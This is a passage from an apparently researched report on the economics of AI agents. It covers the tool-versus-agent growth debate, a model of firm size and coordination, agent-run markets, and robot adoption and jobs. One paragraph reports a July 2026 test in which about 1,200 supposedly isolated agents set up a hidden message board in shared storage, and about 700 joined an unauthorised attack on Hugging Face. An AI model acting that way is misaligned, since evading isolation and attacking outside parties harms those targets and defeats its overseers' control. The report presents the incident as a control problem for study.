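Because of these assumptions, Sytsma describes the results as an upper bound on the economic benefits. That is reasonable given the assumptions about adoption and safety, but the benefits could be larger if AI also makes research easier in ways the model doesn't include.

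### How large the benefits of restraint would have to be

The report estimates how much Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. Discounted at 8% a year, twenty years of Tool World's output is worth about 12 times 2025 GDP. It would need to be worth 10% to 23% more to match Agent World, depending on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk, so the other benefits would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP. (One passage gives the lower figure as 1.3, but the table gives 1.2.) If the growth gap continued after 2045, they would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times 2025 GDP.

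The lowest figure is for the most cautious decision-maker, because much of Agent World's average advantage comes from a few runs with exceptionally large gains, and a cautious person gives those less weight. But no run includes a disaster, so the only risk in this calculation is that agents make the country less rich than hoped.

Adding a possible disaster changes the answer considerably. Under Sytsma's formula for weighing outcomes, a 10% chance of losing all output for the whole period would make even the least cautious decision-maker in the table prefer tools. Most of the others would prefer tools if there were any chance of losing everything. That second result is too extreme to guide policy, because the formula treats zero output as infinitely bad.

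Allowing self-replication to begin one year earlier is worth about 60% of 2025 GDP in the median run, although the estimates range from 20% to 380%. A one-year pause for safety work would therefore cost about half as much as the lowest estimate for giving up agents until 2045.

### The debate over tools and agents

The idea of limiting AI to a tool is older than today's agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent researcher Gwern, quotes an early version from Holden Karnofsky, who compared a safe AI to Google Maps. The software suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

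Gwern argues that competition will push people to give up this control. As software gets faster, human approval becomes the bottleneck, and the person may also start to make the results worse. In chess contests where each team combined people and computers, human judgement once helped, but from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the other team's human player made a mistake.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call choosing between tools and agents a "false choice". A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. They argue that countries have managed to restrict technologies mainly when there were good substitutes, as coal and gas were for nuclear power, and that the advantages of agents are too large for countries to give up. They concede that human cloning is an exception,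 but think cloning would take too long to give any country an advantage. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can choose which kinds of AI to develop first. Design choices affect how useful a tool is. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of software that reads X-rays and offers the radiologist only a diagnosis to accept or reject. A tool built for discussion might help the radiologist reach a diagnosis that neither had initially proposed.

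Supporters of the tool path also think people would lose little by taking it. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that scientists with powerful tools could achieve almost everything people want from AGI. It admits that some cures would come later, but says that people who wait can still build AGI once it is safe, while a catastrophe might be irreversible.

These supporters define tools much more broadly than Sytsma does. In a talk reported in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark accepts systems that combine any two of high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but wants to avoid combining all three. His examples of acceptable tools include self-driving cars. A driverless taxi does a driver's whole job, so in Sytsma's model it would count as extra labour, which Tool World excludes.

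The gap of 3.8 points a year is therefore the growth a country would give up under a stricter policy than Tegmark's. His rule would still allow driverless lorries, automated warehouses and software that handled insurance claims from start to finish. The more of the economy such specialised systems could cover, the less a country would lose by going without AGI, and the weaker the competitive pressure that Barnett and colleagues describe would be.

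## Agents in firms and markets

Sytsma's growth model treats agents as extra workers and assumes that a thousand of them do a thousand times as much as one. In organisations, output rarely grows in proportion to the number of workers. Twenty programmers on one project spend part of each week explaining their work to each other, and another twenty may add very little. The value of a large number of agents therefore depends on how well they work together, and on whether firms or markets organise them.

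### Coase's question

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. A carmaker could in principle employ nobody and buy each weld and coat of paint from whoever offered the best price that day. Coase answered that buying involves costs beyond the price, because the buyer has to find sellers, negotiate, write a contract and check the work. A firm avoids much of this by hiring people on open-ended terms and telling them what to do.

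One giant firm doesn't employ everyone because managing people also has a cost, which grows with the firm. Managers have limited attention, details get lost as instructions pass from person to person, and employees have their own careers to think about. A firm therefore grows until doing one more job in-house costs as much as buying it from outside.

Agents could lower both costs. They could make buying easier by comparing suppliers and drafting contracts, which favours small firms. They could also make a large firm easier to run by passing on all the information they have, instantly and without office politics.

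### Why a mixed team beats a better individual

*Organizing Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind, models what happens to firms when AI can join or replace them. It separates competence, or skill at individual tasks, from coordination, the ability to work productively with others. It defines stages of AI as thresholds on these two scales, chosen for their effects on wages, jobs and the size of firms.

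The main example has 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the opposite scores. Two coordinators score 1 at both. The coders and writers score 0.75 at coordination, and the coordinators score 0.97.

Every product needs both code and writing, so competence is

L = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

This is the average-speed formula again, with two equal legs and an elasticity of one half. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, because weak writing holds back the whole product. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would be more than twice as competent as any of the 14 people, but still less competent than the mixed team. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Copies of one model don't benefit from teamwork in this way, because they all have the same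 weaknesses.

Some evidence for this comes from real people. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), the DeepMind team tested 100 people in six subjects, including mathematics, science and economics. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. The team also found that a person's score in one subject barely predicted their score in another, which is surprising because psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If that usual pattern holds outside this small sample, matching people by their strengths would help less.

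### The best size for a firm

In the example, a firm with m workers and average coordination c produces this much per worker:

output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of coordination. When c is below one, it shrinks as the firm grows. Output per worker peaks where the two effects cancel out. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives φ/(1+m)² = (1−c)/(1+m), so the best size is

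m = φ/(1−c) − 1

Imas and colleagues set φ at 1.75. With coordination at 0.75, the best size is six workers (1.75/0.25 − 1). It rises to 34 workers at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99, and has no limit at 1.

Competence doesn't appear in this last formula. Workers who are twice as skilled produce twice as much at every size, so the best size stays the same. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is slightly "ad hoc", but their general model gives the same result under broader assumptions.

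Six coders in one firm each produce 5.0 units of output and earn 1.49, where 1 is the cost of running one AI copy and a unit of output sells for 0.30. When the writers join, the 12 specialists form two mixed teams of six. Each person then produces 13.8 units and earns 4.13, nearly three times as much, though nobody has become better at coding or writing.

One coordinator then joins each team. The team's total output rises from 82.7 to 91.0, although output per person falls slightly, from 13.8 to 13.0, because a coordinator does little coding or writing. The extra 8.3 units sell for about 2.50, and the coordinator earns 2.41. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than any specialist, and would rank last on a test of individual skill.

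### Four regimes of AI

Any firm in the example can now run as many copies of an AI as it likes, at a cost of 1 each. Anyone who doesn't work gets 0.25 from other sources. There are two markets, a very large one and a niche one whose buyers want at most 200 units.

| | AI's score on both tasks | AI's coordination | AI-only firm in the large market | Specialist pay | Coordinator pay | People in work |
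|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | About 7 copies | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | About 7 copies | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | One giant firm | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | One giant firm | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

*Minimal AGI* matches the average person working alone, a much lower standard than OpenAI's charter sets for AGI. Nobody loses a job, since people with complementary skills are still worth employing. But firms of about seven AI copies can produce a unit for 0.20, so the price falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Specialist pay falls by 30% and coordinator pay by 46%, because skilled people had earned a premium for being scarce (there were only 14 of them) and the number of AI copies isn't limited in that way.

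*Supercompetent AI* outperforms everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than before, so its firms still have about seven copies. The specialists move to the niche market, where their pay falls to less than a tenth of its original level. Coordinators now earn more than specialists because a firm of highly capable but poorly coordinated copies gains a lot from someone who can organise them.

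*Supercooperative AI* has average skills but a coordination score above one. Doubling the number of copies more than doubles output, so the largest firm has the lowest costs and takes over the large market. Human teams survive in the niche market, which is too small for a giant firm to use its advantage. About half of the coordinators' work disappears because AI can organise itself.

The *Superintelligence* regime combines both advantages. All 12 specialists still work in the niche market, but they earn barely more than they would get without a job, and both coordinators are out of work. Imas and colleagues describe only the beginning of this regime and make no claim about human jobs if AI keeps improving.

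Imas and colleagues stress that these model outcomes are not forecasts. The scores, the value of φ and the level of demand are invented to show how the mechanism works. The supercooperative example also has much higher coordination than the superintelligent one (1.60 against 1.05), so comparing the last two rows doesn't isolate the effect of adding competence.

The fall in pay may hurt workers less than its size suggests, because the price of the product falls too. A specialist's pay buys about 14 units of what the firms make before AI arrives, and the same amount with minimal AGI and with supercompetent AI. A coordinator's pay buys 8 units before AI and about 17 with supercompetent AI. Workers can afford less only of the things that AI hasn't made cheaper, which in a real economy would include housing and much personal care.

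The model's least certain prediction is that a single giant firm will emerge. At a coordination score of 1.05, doubling a large firm raises output per copy by only about 3.5%. A chip shortage or an antitrust case could easily cancel that advantage, and Imas and colleagues name regulation and competition between AI providers among the factors that would probably prevent such a firm. In the model, a firm can also rent unlimited copies at a constant price, but a real firm that wanted half the world's computing power would push the price up.

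Even in the model, giant firms shrink once buyers have nearly all they want, because further improvements let a firm meet the same demand with fewer copies.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

AI can replace people within a firm or put their employer out of business. To compare the two, Imas and colleagues raise the pay people can get elsewhere from 0.25 to 1, which is the cost of an AI copy.

In one case, specialists already work alongside AI copies that coordinate very well (0.96). The specialists make the team more competent but coordinate less well than the AI. As the AI's task score rises from 3 to about 3.3, the specialists contribute less, and the firm gradually cuts their number from 4.6 to zero.

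In the other case, the AI's task score stays at 4 and its coordination improves from 0.80. All 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.852. At that point, an AI-only firm of 11 copies produces 13.8 units per copy, as much as the human team produces per person, and for the same cost. Even a slight further improvement makes the AI firm cheaper, and all 12 jobs disappear.

In the second case, the one warning sign is that the specialists' pay falls from 1.14 to 1 before the jobs go, because human teams stay competitive by working for less until they can earn as much elsewhere. Employment figures would not change while pay was falling. In a real labour market, employment would probably decline more smoothly, since firms differ in skill and costs and wouldn't all reach the threshold at once.

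A coordination advantage can also protect jobs after AI has become better at every task. In another of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as people at everything, so on task skills alone a person is worth half as much as a copy of the AI. People score 0.95 on coordination and the AI scores 0.80, which adds 0.14 to a person's value and brings it to 0.64 of a copy's. Firms will therefore still hire people who work for 0.6 of the cost of a copy. Once the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.88, people's advantage adds less than 0.1 and firms stop hiring them at that wage.

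In a note on Substack, Alex Imas concludes that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or the structure of markets. This follows from the model, in which pay adjusts immediately, but real employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff and can save money more easily by not replacing people who leave. As this would suggest, Borri and colleagues found that job advertisements fell after the release of a better coding agent, while advertised wages did not. However, Imas and colleagues cite evidence that starting wages in exposed occupations have fallen by 4.2%, so for now it makes sense to watch both hiring and starting pay for early effects.

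### How well agents work together now

Groups of agents have so far been disappointing. *Organizing Intelligence* cites a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues in which groups of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the workflow. The agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed over work and failed to check results properly. The study tested systems that are now old. A high failure rate alone also doesn't prove that coordination was the problem, because a single agent might have failed too.

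Kim and colleagues made that comparison in a December 2025 study. Adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. Such work is the hardest to share because extra agents add handovers but can't start until the previous step is finished. In groups with no coordination, early errors grew up to 17-fold.

The most useful figures for the model come from Ord, who in 2026 measured how output grows with the number of agents. Output rose in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so a hundred agents achieved between 9 and 23 times as much as one. This power corresponds to the coordination score in the 14-person example. With a score in Ord's range, the best size for an AI-only firm in that example would be two to four copies, compared with seven in the table, where AI has a score of 0.78. The estimates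 leave out the time that a group saves by working in parallel, which Imas and colleagues consider a key advantage of using a group.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, similarly attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs by the most advanced systems to agents working together, and the rest to single agents working for a long time. Agents trained as a group tend to work separately instead of dividing up the job.

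But one incident suggests that agents can organise themselves rather well. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test was graded, and about 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination, since the agents were not doing their assigned tasks. But several hundred agents also carried out a joint plan that nobody had given them. Firms that want to use large groups of agents may find it harder to keep them on the right goal than to get them to cooperate.

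There are good reasons to expect improvement. Copies of a model can share their complete working notes, while people have to summarise theirs. The essay *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* argues that human coordination costs grow faster than the number of people, and that a company run by AGIs all loyal to its chief executive would avoid nearly all of these costs. This assumes that developers can make the AGIs reliably loyal, and the July incident gives some reason to doubt that they can.

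Another approach is to change the rules under which agents work. In Economy of Minds, a system described in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time they develop specialised roles. If methods like this work well, groups of agents could improve without any change in the underlying models. Firms could also combine models from different developers, with different strengths and weaknesses. *Organizing Intelligence* allows only one type of AI, so it leaves out mixed AI teams, which might have some of the same advantages as the coders and writers.

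### What has happened to firms so far

If agents are highly competent but weak at coordination, the model predicts that firms will be smaller and will employ different people. Early data partly fit this prediction. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other start-ups of the same age and have fewer layers of management. In another study, one person with AI produced work as good as that of a two-person team without it.

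The share of managers and entry-level workers at these start-ups is also about 15% lower. The model predicts a lower share of beginners because their skills are the easiest for AI to match. The lower share of managers is harder to explain, since coordinators are supposed to become more valuable. Perhaps the remaining managers now direct agents instead of people, or employees direct the agents themselves and no longer need a manager.

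Freelancers should be among the first to face competition from AI, because they mostly work alone, without a team to protect them. Imas and colleagues see the fall in freelance work as a case of displacement between firms. However, the work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% on Upwork, which is far from the sudden collapse in their example.

### Agents that buy and sell

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines the other half of Coase's comparison, the cost of using markets. Using a market involves finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other party has kept to them. This is mostly office work, which agents could do very cheaply. As these costs fall, a firm has less reason to employ people for work it could buy from outside.

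Agents are expected to spread first in markets where people already pay for help, such as property, recruitment and investment. Selling a house is easier to hand over to an agent than buying one. A seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent needs to know only how the seller weighs one against the other. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light and dozens of other things, many of which are hard to put into words.

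Agents also change how people bargain. People want to finish a negotiation because it takes up their time, but an agent uses only computing power. It can contact fifty landlords at once and start negotiating a summer rental more than a year ahead. It can also read every review and every clause of a phone contract, so phone companies would find it harder to profit from customers who choose the wrong one.

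Prices might still stay above costs. Price differences between shops persisted after the arrival of the internet, which many economists had expected to remove them. Shahidi and colleagues think sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. Agents could also match buyers so closely to the products they like that sellers face less competition. An agent that tells a seller exactly what its user wants may also help the seller work out how much that user would pay.

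Making transactions easier can also cause congestion. If 1,000 people use agents to apply for 100 jobs each instead of 5, employers have 100,000 applications to read instead of 5,000, for the same number of jobs. A tailored cover letter used to show that the applicant was interested, but it no longer does if an agent wrote it in seconds. Each applicant has a good reason to use an agent, but they may all end up worse off.

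One solution is to charge a small fee for each application or message. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, already lets sites charge automated visitors for each page. Another is to change how the market matches applicants with employers, using a method that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant proposes to a first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best proposals and rejects the others. Rejected applicants then try their next choice, until every applicant is matched or has no choices left. The result is that no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the match they have. Most job sites can't use this method because few people will rank hundreds of employers, but an agent that knows its user could rank them for that person.

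The effects of shopping agents depend heavily on who controls them. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the user takes from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a site lends to its visitors. A shop's own agent has better data about its products but may steer customers towards whatever makes the shop the most money. Shops can also block outside agents. Those that earn a lot from advertising have good reason to do so, since banner ads are unlikely to influence what an agent buys. If most large sites blocked outside agents, search costs would fall much less than the theory suggests.

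The share of purchases that agents both choose and complete is a better measure of their role in online shopping than the number of visits they make to shops, because a shopper may use an agent to compare products and then choose without it. It would also help to measure whether buyers got a better deal.

### When agents mainly trade with each other

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers markets in which most buyers and sellers are agents. Suppose two people's agents are trying to book the same holiday flat for the same week. One user cares a lot about being near the beach and the other only slightly. The second user's agent can give up the flat in return for a payment in a virtual currency, and spend it later on something its user wants more. People rarely make such small deals because negotiating them would take more time than they are worth.

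Tomašev and colleagues classify economies of AI agents by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily events inside them affect the ordinary economy. They think the world is heading by default towards a large agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the ordinary economy. The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of the danger. Automated trading is thought to have caused share prices to collapse suddenly, faster than people could react. Agents that handled supplies or wages could spread a similar failure well beyond the stock market.

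A separate currency with limits on exchange would contain some of the damage. But the limits work only if most participants keep to them, and each participant can gain by trading freely with the outside. The limits would also make the agent economy less useful, and sealing it off completely would make it useless.

Inequality is the other main concern. In early experiments, more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users. Agents may bargain thousands of times a day, so a small advantage could add up to a large one. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of virtual currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. The aim, which comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that nobody should prefer someone else's purchases and remaining money to their own. The researchers concede that a better agent will still get more from the same budget.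 A good public agent might therefore help poorer users more than an equal budget would.

### Smaller firms or larger ones

Agents can shrink firms by making it cheaper to buy work from outside, or enlarge them by making it cheaper to manage work in-house. Suppose a company needs a design that costs $100 to make. Buying it from a studio adds $20 for finding the studio, agreeing terms and checking the work, while making it in-house adds $15 for management, so the company does the work itself. If agents cut the added cost of buying to $5 and the cost of management to $10, the company will buy the design and employ fewer people. If the cost of management falls to $3 instead, and the added cost of buying still falls to $5, the company will keep the work in-house.

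For now, buying from suppliers probably has the advantage. A single agent can save a company money on purchases once it can compare offers and draft a standard contract. Running a large firm with agents requires hundreds of them to cooperate, and the measured powers of 0.48 to 0.68 are far below the threshold of one.

In the longer run, the balance could shift towards large firms. Agents in the same firm have the same goal and can share all their information. Agents from different firms have opposing interests, so they withhold information and have to verify each other's identity and guard against manipulation. Large organisations also leave many decisions to local staff because head office doesn't know what they know. If AI can record that local knowledge and use it centrally, smaller, independent businesses will lose one of their main advantages. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects markets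 to suit some situations and central direction others.

The usual statistics could easily miss such a change because they measure a firm's size by its number of employees. A company with ten people and ten thousand agents would look like a small business, even if it supplied half its market. Imas and colleagues recommend counting people and agents together, and comparing each firm's spending on wages with its spending on AI.

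## Robots: why physical work comes later and what it changes

Software can do only the work that passes through a computer. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, cite a 2023 survey in which 34% of American workers did no typing in their jobs. Automating most of their work requires machines that can move things.

Factories have had robots for decades, but most of them follow a fixed program. A welding arm repeats one movement thousands of times and would keep going even if the car frame were missing. Robots in the physical AI stage are meant to look at an unfamiliar scene and work out what to do.

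### From camera image to movement

Many of the leading robots run on a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" and outputs motor commands. Older robots used separate programs for seeing, planning and moving, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, so it can recognise a towel before it has ever controlled an arm. The model receives the latest camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces a short sequence of movements, often lasting about a second. Some models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, start with random numbers and refine them in several passes into a smooth motion. The robot carries out the sequence, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. A software agent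 works in a similar loop, but it can usually undo a bad step.

Developers rely heavily on demonstrations to teach the movements. A person operates the robot by remote control, and the network learns to predict the person's actions from the camera images. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), a contest in simulated housework, gives entrants 20,000 demonstrations averaging about six minutes each. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has run about 100 humanoids under human control for up to 17 hours a day, partly to collect data.

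Simulation provides training experience without wearing out a robot. SkildAI trains its models on simulated robots of many different shapes, and NVIDIA's Cosmos generates artificial examples of how objects move. Developers can also have a robot attempt a task many times and use training to strengthen whatever led to success. GR-RL, a ByteDance model that learns partly in this way, threads shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success at about a fifth of human speed, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

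Broad training of this kind seems to work better than training from scratch for each task. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with single-task models in 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the broad model did at least as well on nearly every task. But it had extra training for those tasks, and Rivière and Denain find that developers still add such training for all the harder jobs. They call the ability to handle new objects and places the main bottleneck, and warn against assuming a robot has it unless a demonstration shows it.

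### Why robots lag behind software agents

Language models learned from billions of pages that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody had been recording the forces and joint angles involved in washing dishes, so robot companies have to produce their own data. Practice is also slower for robots, because they practise in real time and need someone to pick up what they drop, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a coding agent overnight.

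Mistakes also matter more in physical work. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five bad napkins. The same failure rate with wine glasses would be expensive. In cooking, a robot that turns the heat down too late can't undo the mistake.

This helps explain why robots that move around are ahead of robots that handle objects. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Moving around also involves fewer contact forces, which are hard to reproduce in simulation.

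Hardware is another limit. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, though Rivière and Denain argue that working 20 hours a day makes up for it. This is only partly right, because a robot must work at 40% of human speed to do in 20 hours what a person does in an eight-hour shift. At a quarter of human speed, it does only five hours' worth. A humanoid from the company Figure worked at roughly that speed when it sorted packages for an hour with 95% accuracy. Speed matters less in a home, because the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

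Robots get cheaper much more slowly than software does. Kording and Marinescu put the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, at over $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025. At that rate, the price halves every 13 years, while the cost of a given AI task halves about every six months. The robot prices come from a 2021 publication by ARK, an investment firm, so the 2025 price is a forecast.

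### Simulated homes and real ones

Stanford HAI's figures of 89.4% and 12% for robots' success rates both describe simulations, though people sometimes cite the 12% as the success rate in real homes.

The best average score on RLBench, a set of 18 short tasks such as picking up or stacking objects, is 89.4% with 100 demonstrations of each task, up from about 48% in 2022. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest completed the whole household task in 12.4% of attempts and scored about 26% with partial credit. Those tasks take several minutes and may involve searching several rooms, opening things and carrying objects with both hands.

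The comparison therefore shows how much harder long tasks are than short ones, because errors accumulate as they do for a coding agent. It can't be used to measure how much performance drops when a robot moves from a simulator to a real kitchen. The 12.4% result is a year old, and the 2026 contest has 100 tasks instead of 50.

Evidence from real rooms is patchier and mostly comes from the companies. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% for harder items such as jeans. Its robots have tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they often fail on the first try. In Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review, no robot could clean a whole kitchen, none had attempted to make pasta, and those that took out the rubbish had not managed to close the bag.

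### Robots at work

Robots do much better in places arranged to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls a person when it gets stuck. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

Most factory robots are still scripted. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counts 5 million of them worldwide in 2025, up 9% in a year, with more than 600,000 new installations. The world average is 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, while South Korea has 1,066, or about one for every nine employees. Sales of professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, rose 24% to almost 250,000, and nearly half of those move goods.

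Humanoids add only a small amount to these numbers, and exactly how many have shipped is unknown. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three counts for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports another, from the research firm IDC. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives the highest, from the head of a Chinese industry body.

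| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 | China |

The counters agree that the number of humanoid robots is rising, though they may disagree about what qualifies as one, and many of the estimates rest on manufacturers' figures. IDC's count is more than five times that of a year earlier. Counterpoint later added over 16,000 for July to September, bringing its 2026 total past 38,000, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026).

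Humanoid robot prices vary widely. Stanford HAI lists Unitree's R1 from $4,900 and its G1 from $13,500, while the Norwegian company 1X charges about $20,000 for its household robot, NEO. Figure's humanoid costs $130,000. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot had revenue of about $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids. Its average price therefore can't have been much above $31,000.

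Shipment figures are weak evidence of how much work humanoid robots do, since many of the robots go to laboratories or are used by their makers to collect data. One of the better records of actual work comes from a BMW plant in South Carolina, where Figure's robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months. It averaged about 72 parts an hour and ran for perhaps five or six hours per working day. The job was real, but it was repetitive and done in a fixed place, and ordinary industrial robots already do that kind of work well.

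### Robotaxis

In late 2025 Waymo ran about 2,500 driverless taxis and gave around 450,000 rides a week. By September 2026 its service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October Waymo extended its service areas by nearly 250 square miles within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Baidu's Apollo Go, in China, gave about 11 million driverless rides in 2025, up from 4 million the year before.

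California's regulator publishes the most detailed data. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, a quarter more than in late 2025. With more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, that is at most about 24 rides per car per day. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, notes that the cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. So although there is no driver's wage to pay, the fare for each paid mile has to cover the cost of almost two miles of driving.

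According to Waymo's own safety data, its cars had eight injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 198 over the same miles in the same areas.

### Forecasts of the robot market

Two investment banks' forecasts of the humanoid robot market differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because they are for different years. In 2024 Goldman Sachs forecast a market of $38 billion by 2035, with 1.4 million robots shipped that year. In 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast $5 trillion by 2050, with about a billion humanoids in use. For both to be right, the market would have to grow by 38% a year from 2035 to 2050. Morgan Stanley's figure also includes repairs, maintenance and supply chains.

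Goldman Sachs' forecast of 1.4 million robots a year by 2035 looks quite attainable. If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, Counterpoint's total for the year will be about 54,000, and reaching the forecast would take growth of 44% a year, far below the current pace. The revenue forecast, which implies about $27,000 per robot, is less certain. At the price of Unitree's cheapest model, 1.4 million robots would bring in only $7 billion.

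Both banks also earn money from companies that want investors to believe in robots. Rivière and Denain estimate the whole market for industrial robots at about $40 billion and warehouse robotics at $10 billion to $15 billion. Even the 2035 forecast therefore implies that humanoids would be catching up with an industry that took half a century to build.

### What earlier robots did to jobs

The best-known study of robots and employment, *Robots and Jobs* (2020) by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some areas had many jobs in industries that were adopting robots quickly, such as carmaking, and others had few. To avoid mistaking local troubles for the effect of robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each area's exposure from the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. They found that one more robot per thousand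 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. If about 60% of people have jobs, that is roughly three jobs lost per robot.

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found more positive effects in *Robots at Work* (2018), which compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and lowered prices. They did not significantly reduce total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

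Later studies of single countries also reached different results. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found in 2021 that new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced. Most workers who already had a factory job kept it and moved to new tasks, so the harm fell on young people who would otherwise have taken factory jobs. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito found that falling robot prices increased both the number of robots and employment.

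Studies of individual firms explain part of the disagreement. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased their output by 20% to 25% within four years and their employment by about 10%, while firms without robots lost jobs. In France, Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found the same pattern, with losses at competitors large enough to reduce employment in the industry as a whole. Looking only at the firms with robots would therefore suggest that robots create jobs. In a country that exports much of its output, some of the losses can also fall on competitors abroad, which may have helped Germany and Japan.

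The evidence that robots raise productivity is fairly strong. Their effect on employment seems to depend on how much sales grow and what other work displaced workers can find.

### How far scripted robots are a guide

The second condition is the most likely to change. German workers could move into services because a welding arm can't serve food or look after a patient. A general-purpose robot might do those jobs too. It could also work in small workshops that can't pay engineers to design a production line around a machine, and on building sites, where the layout changes every day.

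The American estimate can't simply be scaled up either, because it comes from a period when the country added about one robot per thousand workers. Multiplying it by a hundred gives a 20-point fall in the share of people in work, but that calculation leaves out the new industries and the changes in prices and government policy that so many robots would bring.

Rivière and Denain describe the view that factories have already split their work into tasks that simple machines can do and tasks that need human judgement, which would leave little for a more dexterous robot to add. This is plausible for a car plant, but much less so for a hospital or a hotel. The earlier studies are a better guide to what happens within an industry after robots arrive than to how many industries robots will reach.

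### Intelligence saturation

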